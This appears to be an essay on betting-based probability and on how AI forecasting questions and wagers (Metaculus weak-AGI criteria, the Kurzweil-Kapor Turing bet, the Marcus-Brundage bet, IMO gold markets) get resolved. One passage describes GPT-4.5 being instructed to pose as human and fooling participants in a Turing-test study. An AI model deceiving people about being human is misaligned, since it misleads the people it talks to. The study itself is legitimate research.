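Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit of Everest before they died on the mountain in 1924. If they did, she thinks there is a 30% chance that something, perhaps film from a lost camera, will one day prove it. If they didn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that something will prove they didn't.

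| What happens | Chance | Bet that they did | Bet that they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone proves that they did | 6% | $1 | nothing |
| Someone proves that they didn't | 8% | nothing | $1 |
| Nobody ever finds out | 86% | nothing | nothing |

Ana values the bets at 6 and 8 cents, a total of 14 cents. If she sells both at those prices, she loses 86 cents if anyone finds out the answer and keeps 14 cents if nobody does, so she isn't certain to lose money. If she were willing to pay 60 and 50 cents, someone could sell her both for $1.10 and owe her at most $1, so she would be certain to lose at least 10 cents. To avoid a certain loss, her two prices can add up to less than a dollar but not more.

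Her prices also poorly reflect what she thinks happened. She believes failure is four times as likely as success, but her two prices are nearly equal because she expects success to be easier to prove.

Weatherson concedes that premise 5 is "obviously unrealistic and economically suspect". A bet's resale price can differ from its value to someone who keeps it, and a trader might pay 10 cents for the summit bet in the hope of selling it for 15 when the next expedition sets out. The meaning of "not" is also a problem. Weatherson pictures knowledge as a tree whose branches are discoveries people might make. Under the usual rule for such trees, not-A holds at any point from which no branch leads to A. A bet against the summit would then win as soon as it was certain that nobody could ever prove the ascent, even if Mallory had reached the top. Flaminio and colleagues would price bets for and against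 the ascent at zero in that situation.

The bets also don't fit one of Weatherson's reasons for wanting such probabilities. Critics of standard probability theory want to allow a low degree of belief in both A and not-A when a person has no evidence either way. But Ana's prices are low because she expects little evidence in the future, however much she has now. A historian with an excellent case that the climbers failed might quote the same few cents. Someone who knows nothing about a coin about to land should still quote prices that sum to a dollar.

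### What a No share is a bet on

Most real markets don't have a bet that pays only when someone disproves the claim. Suppose traders bet on whether the two climbers reached the summit, and the market resolves No unless someone proves by a deadline that they did. If Ana's probabilities are for the period up to the deadline, she values a Yes share at 6 cents, as before, but a No share at 94 cents. The two values must sum to a dollar, because one of the shares always pays a dollar. If the shares cost 90 cents together, anyone could buy both and make 10 cents for certain.

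Ana is only 80% sure that the climbers failed. Of the No share's 94 cents, 8 come from cases where they failed and someone proves it, 72 from cases where they failed and nobody proves it, and 14 from cases where they reached the top and nobody proves it. The No share is therefore a bet that nobody will prove by the deadline that they reached the top. This counts as an event even by de Finetti's strictest standard, because anyone can check the next morning whether such a proof has appeared.

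Changing the rule for unsettled bets changes the prices again, with Ana's beliefs the same throughout:

| If nobody finds out | Bet that they did | Bet that they didn't | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bet pays | 6¢ | 8¢ | 14¢ |
| The market resolves No | 6¢ | 94¢ | $1 |
| Both sides take back their stakes | 43¢ | 57¢ | $1 |
| Each share pays 50 cents | 49¢ | 51¢ | $1 |

None of the prices for "they did" is 20 cents.

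Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, makes a similar point against another part of Weatherson's theory, his treatment of vague claims. The claim that a man with thinning hair is bald, for example, may be neither true nor false. If bettors call off the bet in such cases, its price is the probability that the claim is true given that it is either true or false. If the bet pays out in part, the price is the claim's expected degree of truth. If it pays nothing, the price is the probability that the claim is true. Dietz prefers the last of these, but a betting argument can support any of the three, depending on the terms of the bet.

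### Can belief be separated from the bet?

The obvious objection to Weatherson is that Ana's 6 and 8 cents are ordinary probabilities of two discoveries, not her degrees of belief in the claim and its denial. Together with the 86% chance of no discovery, they sum to one, so someone can accept every price in the first table and keep classical logic. Weatherson's argument has force mainly against people who say that belief is nothing more than a readiness to bet. They have to give up either that definition or the rule that a person's degrees of belief in a claim and its denial sum to one. Harman used the point to argue against basing the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on probabilities, but did not take up intuitionistic probability himself.

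De Finetti probably did not hold the view that the argument attacks. According to Berkovitz, he regarded betting as a way to measure beliefs that people already have. He worried that a bookmaker's presence might lead people to misstate their beliefs, a worry that would make no sense if the quoted price were the belief by definition. He later preferred to measure beliefs with a version of the Brier score, and Berkovitz argues that the score should leave out unverifiable claims. Ramsey changed his account too. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up a psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

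If bets are only a way to measure belief, they can miss differences in belief. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that the climbers reached the summit, with a 10% chance of proof if they did and a 20% chance of proof if they didn't. Ana puts the chance that they reached it at 20%, but both get a 6% chance of proof that the climbers succeeded, an 8% chance of proof that they failed and an 86% chance of no proof. They will therefore agree on the price of every bet that depends only on which of these three outcomes occurs, though Ben thinks the climbers probably succeeded and Ana thinks they probably failed. Their disagreement would affect their bets if a new expedition promised a search that was certain to give the answer. Ben would then pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the climbers reached the summit, and Ana only 20 cents. The difference therefore matters even to a strict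 follower of de Finetti, who might call it useless if it had no effect on any bet.

One could even imagine an ideal judge who knows what happened in 1924 and will settle any bet. Ana's prices would then be 20 and 80 cents, which match her beliefs and sum to a dollar. De Finetti's flexible attitude leaves some room for such a judge, since Berkovitz says it covers highly idealised kinds of verification. But nobody can trade with an imaginary judge. To work out what she would pay, Ana has to ask herself how likely she thinks the ascent was, so the bet expresses her belief but doesn't explain or measure it.

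There must also be a fact for the judge to know. Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, considers events whose descriptions stay imprecise whatever evidence comes in, for instance because a measuring device has limited accuracy. Suppose a thermometer reads to the nearest degree and the bet is that the temperature is above 20.3. A reading of 21 or more wins the bet, but a reading of 20 leaves it unsettled. If the first has a 30% chance and the second 25%, the probability that the temperature is above 20.3 is at least 30% and at most 55%. Milne finds that such bounds behave well in the simplest model of imprecision. In other models, he concludes, bets suggest ways to assign probabilities "but nothing works well". A dispute over what "artificial general intelligence" means would give an all-knowing judge similar trouble.

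De Finetti's more practical remedy was to attach probabilities to "E given H", where H is an observation that would verify E. Baratgin describes the matching bet in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*. A person wins if H and E both occur and loses if H occurs without E, and the bet is called off if H does not occur. This is the refund rule in the table. It brings the sum back to a dollar, but the 43-cent price reflects the chance that the climbers reached the summit *given that someone finds out*, which is 6% divided by 14%. Ben would also pay 43 cents.

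As with annulled bets on the robot, the price matches Ana's belief only if the truth is equally likely to be discovered whether the claim is true or false. That probably isn't the case on Everest, because a photograph from the summit would prove success, but film without one would not prove failure.

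## Conditions that need a test nobody may run

One of the best-known forecasts about AI comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). People often quote the median answer as the date when AGI will arrive, but Metaculus can't settle the question until somebody runs the tests and publishes the results.

To count, a single system must:

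1. reliably pass a Turing test "of the type" that would earn a silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest;
2. do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to;
3. score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
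4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A combination of four separate programs would not qualify.

### The prize and the exam papers

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people. Its silver medal was for a program that could pass as human in text, and no program won it before the contest stopped running. The criterion can still be met, because the words "of the type" allow a similar test. But no organiser now holds one every year. Somebody has to recruit the judges and choose a time limit, and Metaculus then has to decide whether the test is close enough to the original.

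Metaculus resolved the separate question about the silver medal as Ambiguous. That question named the prize, so it had no such leeway. Annulled might seem the better label under the platform's definitions, because the problem was a failed assumption rather than unclear facts. Neither label shows whether a program could have won the medal by then.

The limit on exam papers is harder to work around because it concerns how the developer built the system. Anyone with a model and an SAT paper can test the model in an afternoon, but the score doesn't show what was in the training data. Developers train on text from much of the web, where exam papers and practice questions are common. To be sure of meeting the condition, a company would have to search its data, remove all but nine exams and train a model on the rest. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that anyone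 would do this to satisfy Metaculus. The restriction is sensible because a model that has seen many old papers may do well without being good at mathematics, but outsiders can't confirm that a model meets it without the developer's help.

Metaculus ran another question about the exam, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*. Its 394 forecasters put the chance at 70%. As of December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved.

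Not everyone reads the criteria so strictly. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) relayed a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that counted three of the four criteria as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game remained. But Metaculus requires one system to meet all four criteria, and these are three different models. GPT-4's SAT score would also count only if OpenAI had trained it on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is unlikely.

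AI developers have largely moved on from *Montezuma's Revenge* to newer games. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist tried OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the Metaculus question. The hobbyist thinks the question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remains open because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement. But the agent struggled with spatial relationships, so a lack of testing wasn't the only obstacle in that case.

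Requiring all four results makes the problem worse. Suppose a system can do everything on the list, and each ability independently has a 50% chance of being demonstrated in a way Metaculus accepts. The chance that all four are is about 6%.

### A developer's word or a committee's vote

A companion question drops the word "weakly" and sets harder criteria for a general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify it as an AI and can send images and audio as well as text. It must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. It must score at least 75% on every subject in a large multiple-choice exam, with an average of 90%. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the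 first attempt.

The question can resolve in three ways:

- a direct demonstration that one system meets all the criteria;
- a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet them;
- a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing.

If a demonstration were the only way to resolve the question, *v* would depend on whether someone with a leading AI system also cared about model cars. A developer's statement takes less effort and would cover a system that nobody has tested on the full list, but it relies on an interested party, which raises *f*. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI and the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test. His remark therefore can't settle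 the Metaculus question, which needs a statement about its own criteria, and a company has little reason to make one.

The committee can rule without either, so it is the best safeguard against a test never being run, provided the question's author is still willing to convene it and can find two experts.

The resolution date is the first day on which a public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the committee accepts the system years later. If a developer describes a qualifying system in 2029 and the committee votes in 2032, the resolution date is in 2029. But if the developer never mentions one of the capabilities, the resolution date is the day somebody first reports it publicly.

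### What the forecast dates measure

Metaculus had resolved neither question when its forecasters gave their most recent medians, in the second half of 2026: 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. In June Metaculus had shown 23 June 2028 and February 2033. The weakly general forecast had been moving the other way before that, as the earlier figures from Metaculus show:

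| Date of forecast | Median | 25%–75% range | Time to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 – May 2029 | 22 months |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 – May 2030 | 19 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | 24 months |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | about a year |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median date moved later by 20 months, although AI improved quickly. Forecasters may have kept finding the criteria harder than they had thought, or they may have been waiting for someone to run a test. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a system can already meet every criterion, but sees only a 30% chance each year that someone will prove it to Metaculus' satisfaction. Her median is then 23 months away. After a year without proof, it is still 23 months away, so the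 date has moved a year later. The first three rows roughly fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if she always thought the capability itself was two years away.

The drop later in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect better models, or a growing belief that Metaculus will accept looser evidence.

A system must have the abilities before anyone can correctly rule that it has them, so a forecaster's median date for the capability can't be later than her median date for a correct ruling. Anyone who trusts the forecasters can therefore conclude that a system that meets these criteria will probably exist by September 2027. It may well exist sooner, but there is no way to tell from the forecast how much sooner.

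### A Turing test with an organiser

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic predictions about AI, and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, avoided some of these difficulties by specifying who would run their test. Their wager, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

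*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet. A committee appoints three judges and three people who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four candidates for two hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

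The interviews for one trial take 24 hours of the judges' combined time and 18 hours of the human candidates'. A session consists of at least three trials, according to the rules quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, so it takes at least 126 hours of people's time, not counting recruitment. At $50 an hour, that would cost $6,300. A foundation could afford this, but the test is too large for a curious blogger to run as a weekend project.

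The tests that have made headlines were much shorter. In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that this was not the test in the bet. Kurzweil talked to the chatbot, was unimpressed and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

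A stronger result came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time and then decide which was the person. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. The Kurzweil-Kapor rules would allow the persona, since they let all the candidates make up their life stories, but the length of the test would be an obstacle. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or wait for it to contradict itself. The experiment should make it seem more likely that a computer could pass the longer test, but it doesn't settle the bet.

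In Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter" even if AI is clever enough. That seems too strong, since Jones and Bergen got GPT-4.5 to play a human with only a written instruction. But a capable AI could also miss a milestone because its developer won't let it try.

The same trader expects the foundation to hold a test in 2029 at the latest, and forecasters may be relying on that. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about this bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. At the same time, their median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was 10 May 2029, with a one-in-four chance that it would take until after October 2033, which implies a 50% to 75% chance of a pass before 2030.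 The two tests may differ in difficulty, and different people may have answered. But forecasters would also be expected to give Kurzweil higher odds if they think that his test with Kapor will take place and are less sure that the other will.

An organiser can also fail, and Kurzweil and Kapor need the foundation's betting site to last for 27 years. The essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says the project never caught on and its website was effectively unusable for several years, and recommends winding it down.

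Kurzweil and Kapor could end their bet without a test if one of them conceded. A bettor on the same site has done this before. In May 2017 the fund manager Ted Seides conceded a ten-year bet with Warren Buffett about whether hedge funds would beat the stock market, with months still to run. Manifold's market on the Kurzweil-Kapor bet pays Yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, and has traded at 60%. If Kapor conceded and the foundation announced Kurzweil's win, Yes holders would collect even though no computer had taken the test.

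### Any two of seven

Matthew Barnett, who wrote that Metaculus question, has conceded a bet. In April 2022 he and a fellow researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, responded to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven conditions and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would come true. Takers could get even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030 they had to risk $3 to win $1, which made sense only if they thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more of the conditions would come true.

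The three benchmark conditions required a "public document" showing a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH without a calculator, or above 80% on competition-level programming problems. Someone had to run these tests and publish the scores, which developers had reason to do because they were already competing on such benchmarks and advertising the results. But developers usually published only an average score for MMLU, and the bet needed a score for each subject.

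Other conditions relied more on someone's goodwill:

- For a robot that unloads a dishwasher, the video or report had to include its error rate and enough information to work out its speed. If the bettors disagreed, they would email the first author and ask whether the robot met the terms.
- For self-driving cars, Tesla itself had to publish an error rate that included the mistakes its human drivers had prevented.
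- For a training run costing $1 billion, the two sides agreed on a method of estimating the cost from cloud computing prices, so they did not need the developer to disclose it.
- For a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, they borrowed the criteria from another bet, without its requirement that the model be open-source.

They also excluded benchmark results from any model that had seen test questions in training, which outsiders can rarely check, as with the SAT.

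The takers were protected because any two of the seven conditions were enough. If AI has met all seven, and each has an independent 50% chance of adequate public evidence, at least two will have it 94% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a question that requires all four of its criteria resolves Yes 6% of the time. The chances aren't independent, since one secretive developer could withhold several results, but the advantage of needing only some of the evidence is large.

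One commenter on the offer thought that an advanced AI could surely solve the mathematics problems, and that the only uncertainty was "whether someone invests the time, given it's not profitable". The commenter turned out to be too pessimistic about whether anyone would run the test, at least for mathematics. Another objected that a taker who won the 2030 bet would earn 33% for tying up money for eight years, less than the commenter expected from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to split the wager into a series of two-year contracts, because they recognised that a distant payoff is a weak incentive.

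Two people, Barnett and Besiroglu, took the bet. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Barnett later called the bet a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress, because the MMLU trend already pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. Both men conceded at least two years before the earlier deadline. Conceding early avoided the work of collecting documents and arguing over subject scores, but it depended on the losers caring more about being seen as honest than about keeping $1,000.

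### Ten tasks and a panel

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, had less luck finding an opponent in 2022. He challenged Elon Musk to bet on five tasks, and others added money until the pool reached $500,000, as Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount, but Musk did not reply. On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight by then:

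1. Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and answer questions about it.
2. Do much the same for new novels.
3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description or from talking to a non-expert.
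7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must do tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

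Marcus has staked $2,000 for charity and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 91%. Marcus has asked readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds. Both men have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. This makes losing less painful for both, but the ratio of the stakes is still ten to one.

Both men agree to a panel of judges with broad discretion, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. The panel decides whether each task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, "say, 1 million dollars of compute + 10 person-weeks of effort". It should not count a task as failed just because no system attempted it, for instance if doing so was not profitable.

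This feasibility clause addresses the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Brundage doesn't need a company to try the obituary task before the deadline. If nobody has tried it, the judges can commission a test in early 2028, using a system that existed in December 2027 and that its developer still offers. They can also reason from similar tasks that AI has already done.

The limit of $1 million in computing per task defines what counts as feasible, but nobody has set that money aside for testing. Trying all ten tasks at the limit would cost $10 million in computing and take about two years of one person's work, to settle a bet worth $22,000. The judges will therefore have to estimate much of what AI *could* have done, on which reasonable people can differ widely. A generous panel might pass AI on a task it would have failed in practice, so the clause can raise *f* as well as *v*. If the judges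 can't decide, Marcus presumably wins, because Brundage needs them to find that AI can do eight of the tasks.

An AI's ability is easier to estimate on some tasks than on others. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage replaced "arbitrary proofs" with a test in which the AI must correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in computer-readable libraries or that take little extra reading to reach, though the page limit for that reading had not yet been announced. There is no such test for a Pulitzer-calibre novel. Discoveries are even harder to estimate, because it is hard to show that an AI could make one except by having it do so, and scientists often need years to recognise that a result has changed their field.

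Brundage can't avoid these tasks. If the judges pass AI on all six everyday and professional tasks and on the mathematical proofs, he has seven and still needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery. Even if AI can do all ten tasks, he could still lose. If the judges have an independent 80% chance of accepting each one, he wins 68% of the time, well short of the 91% he needs. To reach 91%, he would need about an 89% chance on each task.

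In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on related questions still thought AI was likely to manage some of the tasks. They gave 99% to AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and 90% to AI converting proofs.

The panel has not yet had to rule. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he hoped to see how Astra would do. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's performance in unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the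 median human on 96% of the levels. A judge might accept these results, obtained at a small fraction of the permitted cost, as good evidence for the video-game task, or might object that puzzles built for a benchmark are not "almost any new video game". AGI Society, which includes the ten tasks in its comparison of proposed tests for general intelligence, found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

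The judges will also have to interpret "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the November 2026 proof amazing but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI for months. If the judges take the same view, the proof won't count as a discovery under the bet, however important it is.

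## One olympiad result, several different payouts

In July 2025 two AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days. People had been betting on this milestone for years, under many different wordings. One small market paid out on Yes within three days of the first announcement. In another, with $1 million in trades, Yes shares ended up almost worthless. The contest was the same, so most of the difference comes from the resolution criteria and the people who applied them.

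### Under 8% against over 16%

Manifold's main market on the milestone grew out of an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event on which their odds would differ. They chose the IMO Grand Challenge, in which a group of AI researchers invited others to build a system that could win a gold medal. Yudkowsky put the chance of success at 16% or more. Christiano at first thought 2025 was too soon, but after looking up old problems and medal thresholds he gave 8% to an AI winning gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Both forecasts required the AI to exist before the contest, so that it couldn't have learned the answers.

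Yudkowsky complained that the challenge's open-source rule could prevent a Yes "even where the technical capability exists". But the rule also lets people be sure that the AI solved the problems without seeing them in advance, as a trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* points out. The rule lowers *f*, but it can lower *v* much more.

The two men staked no money. Christiano proposed that the winner should gain credibility instead, by an amount that depended on how much probability each had given to what happened:

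after a gold medal: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

after no gold medal: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

An observer who had trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, and otherwise would give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of information and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. The creator of the Manifold market converted this into stakes. If both men start with 1,000 points, Christiano risks 333 and Yudkowsky 37, at odds of 9 to 1. After a gold medal, Christiano has 667 points and Yudkowsky 1,333. Otherwise, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky 963.

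One reader thought this was far too much weight to give a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved his figures to a footnote.

The calculation also assumes that everyone finds out what AI can do. If both men had thought that a gold-level AI had only a 50% chance of coming to light, with no risk of a mistaken Yes, Yudkowsky would have given a Yes ruling 8% and Christiano 4%. A Yes would still double Yudkowsky's relative weight, but a No would favour Christiano by a factor of only 0.96 / 0.92, or about 1.04, because it might just mean that nobody had checked. If the chance of a mistaken Yes, *f*, were 0.02, a Yes would raise Yudkowsky's relative weight by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.

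### Two announcements in three days

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025. An experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a day, without tools or internet access. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

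Google DeepMind announced on Monday 21 July that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved the same five problems for the same score, also within the time limits. The olympiad's coordinators had graded the proofs, and the president of the IMO confirmed the 35 points. Google had delayed its announcement because the organisers wanted the students to be recognised first.

OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them. But outsiders couldn't run the model, so they had to take OpenAI's word that the model had kept to the time limits and used no tools. The company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

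The mathematician Terence Tao, a former contestant, refused to comment on any result that a company reported itself without disclosing its method in advance. He pointed out that the contest becomes much easier if a team leader may rewrite the questions, give the students days instead of hours, or submit only the best of six answers. The leader could also quietly withdraw a team that failed. Because a company could hide its failures in the same way, a bettor has reason to expect more news of successes than of failures.

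A Yes result also depended on someone deciding to enter. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team at OpenAI took on the project only a few months before the contest. In late 2024, a trader on the main market had listed several ways Yes could lose, one of which was that a test would be costly and Google DeepMind might not run one.

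### From the scores to the rulings

The main Manifold market required only one of the two men to acknowledge success. When asked how they would handle borderline cases, Yudkowsky said they would probably work it out and write it up. Christiano published his terms before the contest, in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a credible public announcement that an AI had solved enough problems for gold, without partial credit. A company could do its own grading if the result looked defensible. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle at his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

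His terms had different defaults for different gaps in the evidence. If a company didn't say how long its system had run, even when asked, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had broken the time limit. If the company might have adjusted the system after seeing the problems, he would assume it hadn't, so long as the attempt came within a week of the contest. The terms also barred a company from making a hundred attempts and reporting only the one that worked.

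Traders had also spent months on whether the AI had to be built before the contest, as in Christiano's forecast, or whether the capability only had to exist by the end of the year, as in Yudkowsky's. A trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* expected every model to have seen the 2025 problems by December, and worried that one lenient judge would be enough for a Yes. The results came so quickly that the difference in timing hardly mattered. Both results look like a clear Yes on Christiano's terms.

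The main market had traded near 85% earlier in the year but was at 45% shortly before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The jump did not resolve the market, but it showed that traders expected one of the two men to acknowledge the result.

Manifold cancelled another version of the same question in December 2024, seven months before the 2025 contest, so the N/A ruling dated 9 December on that version's page is not a verdict on the contest. The cancelled version seems to have been a sweepstakes copy, in which traders could win cash prizes. When a trader asked why it had closed, the reply was that the criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes and that the conversion had been hasty. The play-money market continued under the same criteria.

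Other Manifold markets used different tests. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required an AI to "win Gold" in the competition, and its author had settled the mathematics part as Yes by 22 July. No AI won a medal, because medals are for students, so the author evidently accepted a gold-medal score instead.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* traded at 52% before the contest. It required reliable publications to report the result by 20 August, a month after the contest, which left time for grading but little time for the solutions to leak into training data. Both announcements came about a month before the deadline, so a No resolution would have been hard to justify.

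Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was about whether members of the public could have got gold with an AI already available to them, so it excluded internal systems like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The author resolved it as No on 29 July, citing tests by MathArena, a project that tries public models on new contest problems.

One trader objected that researchers had just reported using better prompts to get a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model publicly available before the contest. The author replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that a prompt containing the answers would produce a perfect score too. The author offered to pay Yes bettors twice what they would have won if someone found a prompting method that worked on the 2025 problems and also got close to gold on the 2026 ones with the same models.

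This ruling was reasonable, though it doesn't settle what the public models could do. A fair test has to rule out help from people who know the solutions, but an AI may need careful prompting to show its ability. The author's offer dealt with this by naming a further test. However, somebody would have had to run year-old models on the next contest to claim the money.

### One clause removed

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet with Michael Vassar, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its conditions were similar to those of a Metaculus question, except that the AI did not have to be open-source. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed to adjudicate if the two sides disagreed. A reader posted OpenAI's announcement under the bet the day it came out. The terms required only the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent contest,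 so the July results appear to meet them.

The open-source version was still unresolved after the contest. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 21 June 2026 just before the contest and 15 August 2026 afterwards, a delay of eight weeks even though AI had just reached gold. This makes sense if forecasters had given an open-source system some chance of winning gold in 2025, because once it missed that contest, the next was not until July 2026.

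Polymarket offered the largest real-money market. The first sentence of its rules required only that "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. But the rules then listed two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and said the market would resolve Yes if either showed that an AI had won. Neither source organised the olympiad or graded the July results.

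The Grand Challenge required an open-source AI, and traders understood that it also called for proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used private models and written their proofs in ordinary language. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with formal proofs, but it still did not meet the open-source requirement. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, is also for openly shared models. A trader noted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the prize's entrants lagged behind the best private systems.

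The market drew 929 traders, and Yes last traded at a tenth of a cent. Trades at that price took place around the turn of the year, when neither source had declared a winner and the deadline was imminent or past. Traders clearly regarded No as settled, whatever they thought about the mathematics.

Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on verification by the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets. It had $88,019 in trades and offered Yes at 30 cents before the contest. On a literal reading, it should have resolved the same way as Polymarket's market.

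| Bet | What Yes required | Ruling or latest price after the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Main Manifold market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 93%, up from 45% |
| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI wins gold in 2025 | Yes, by 22 July 2025 |
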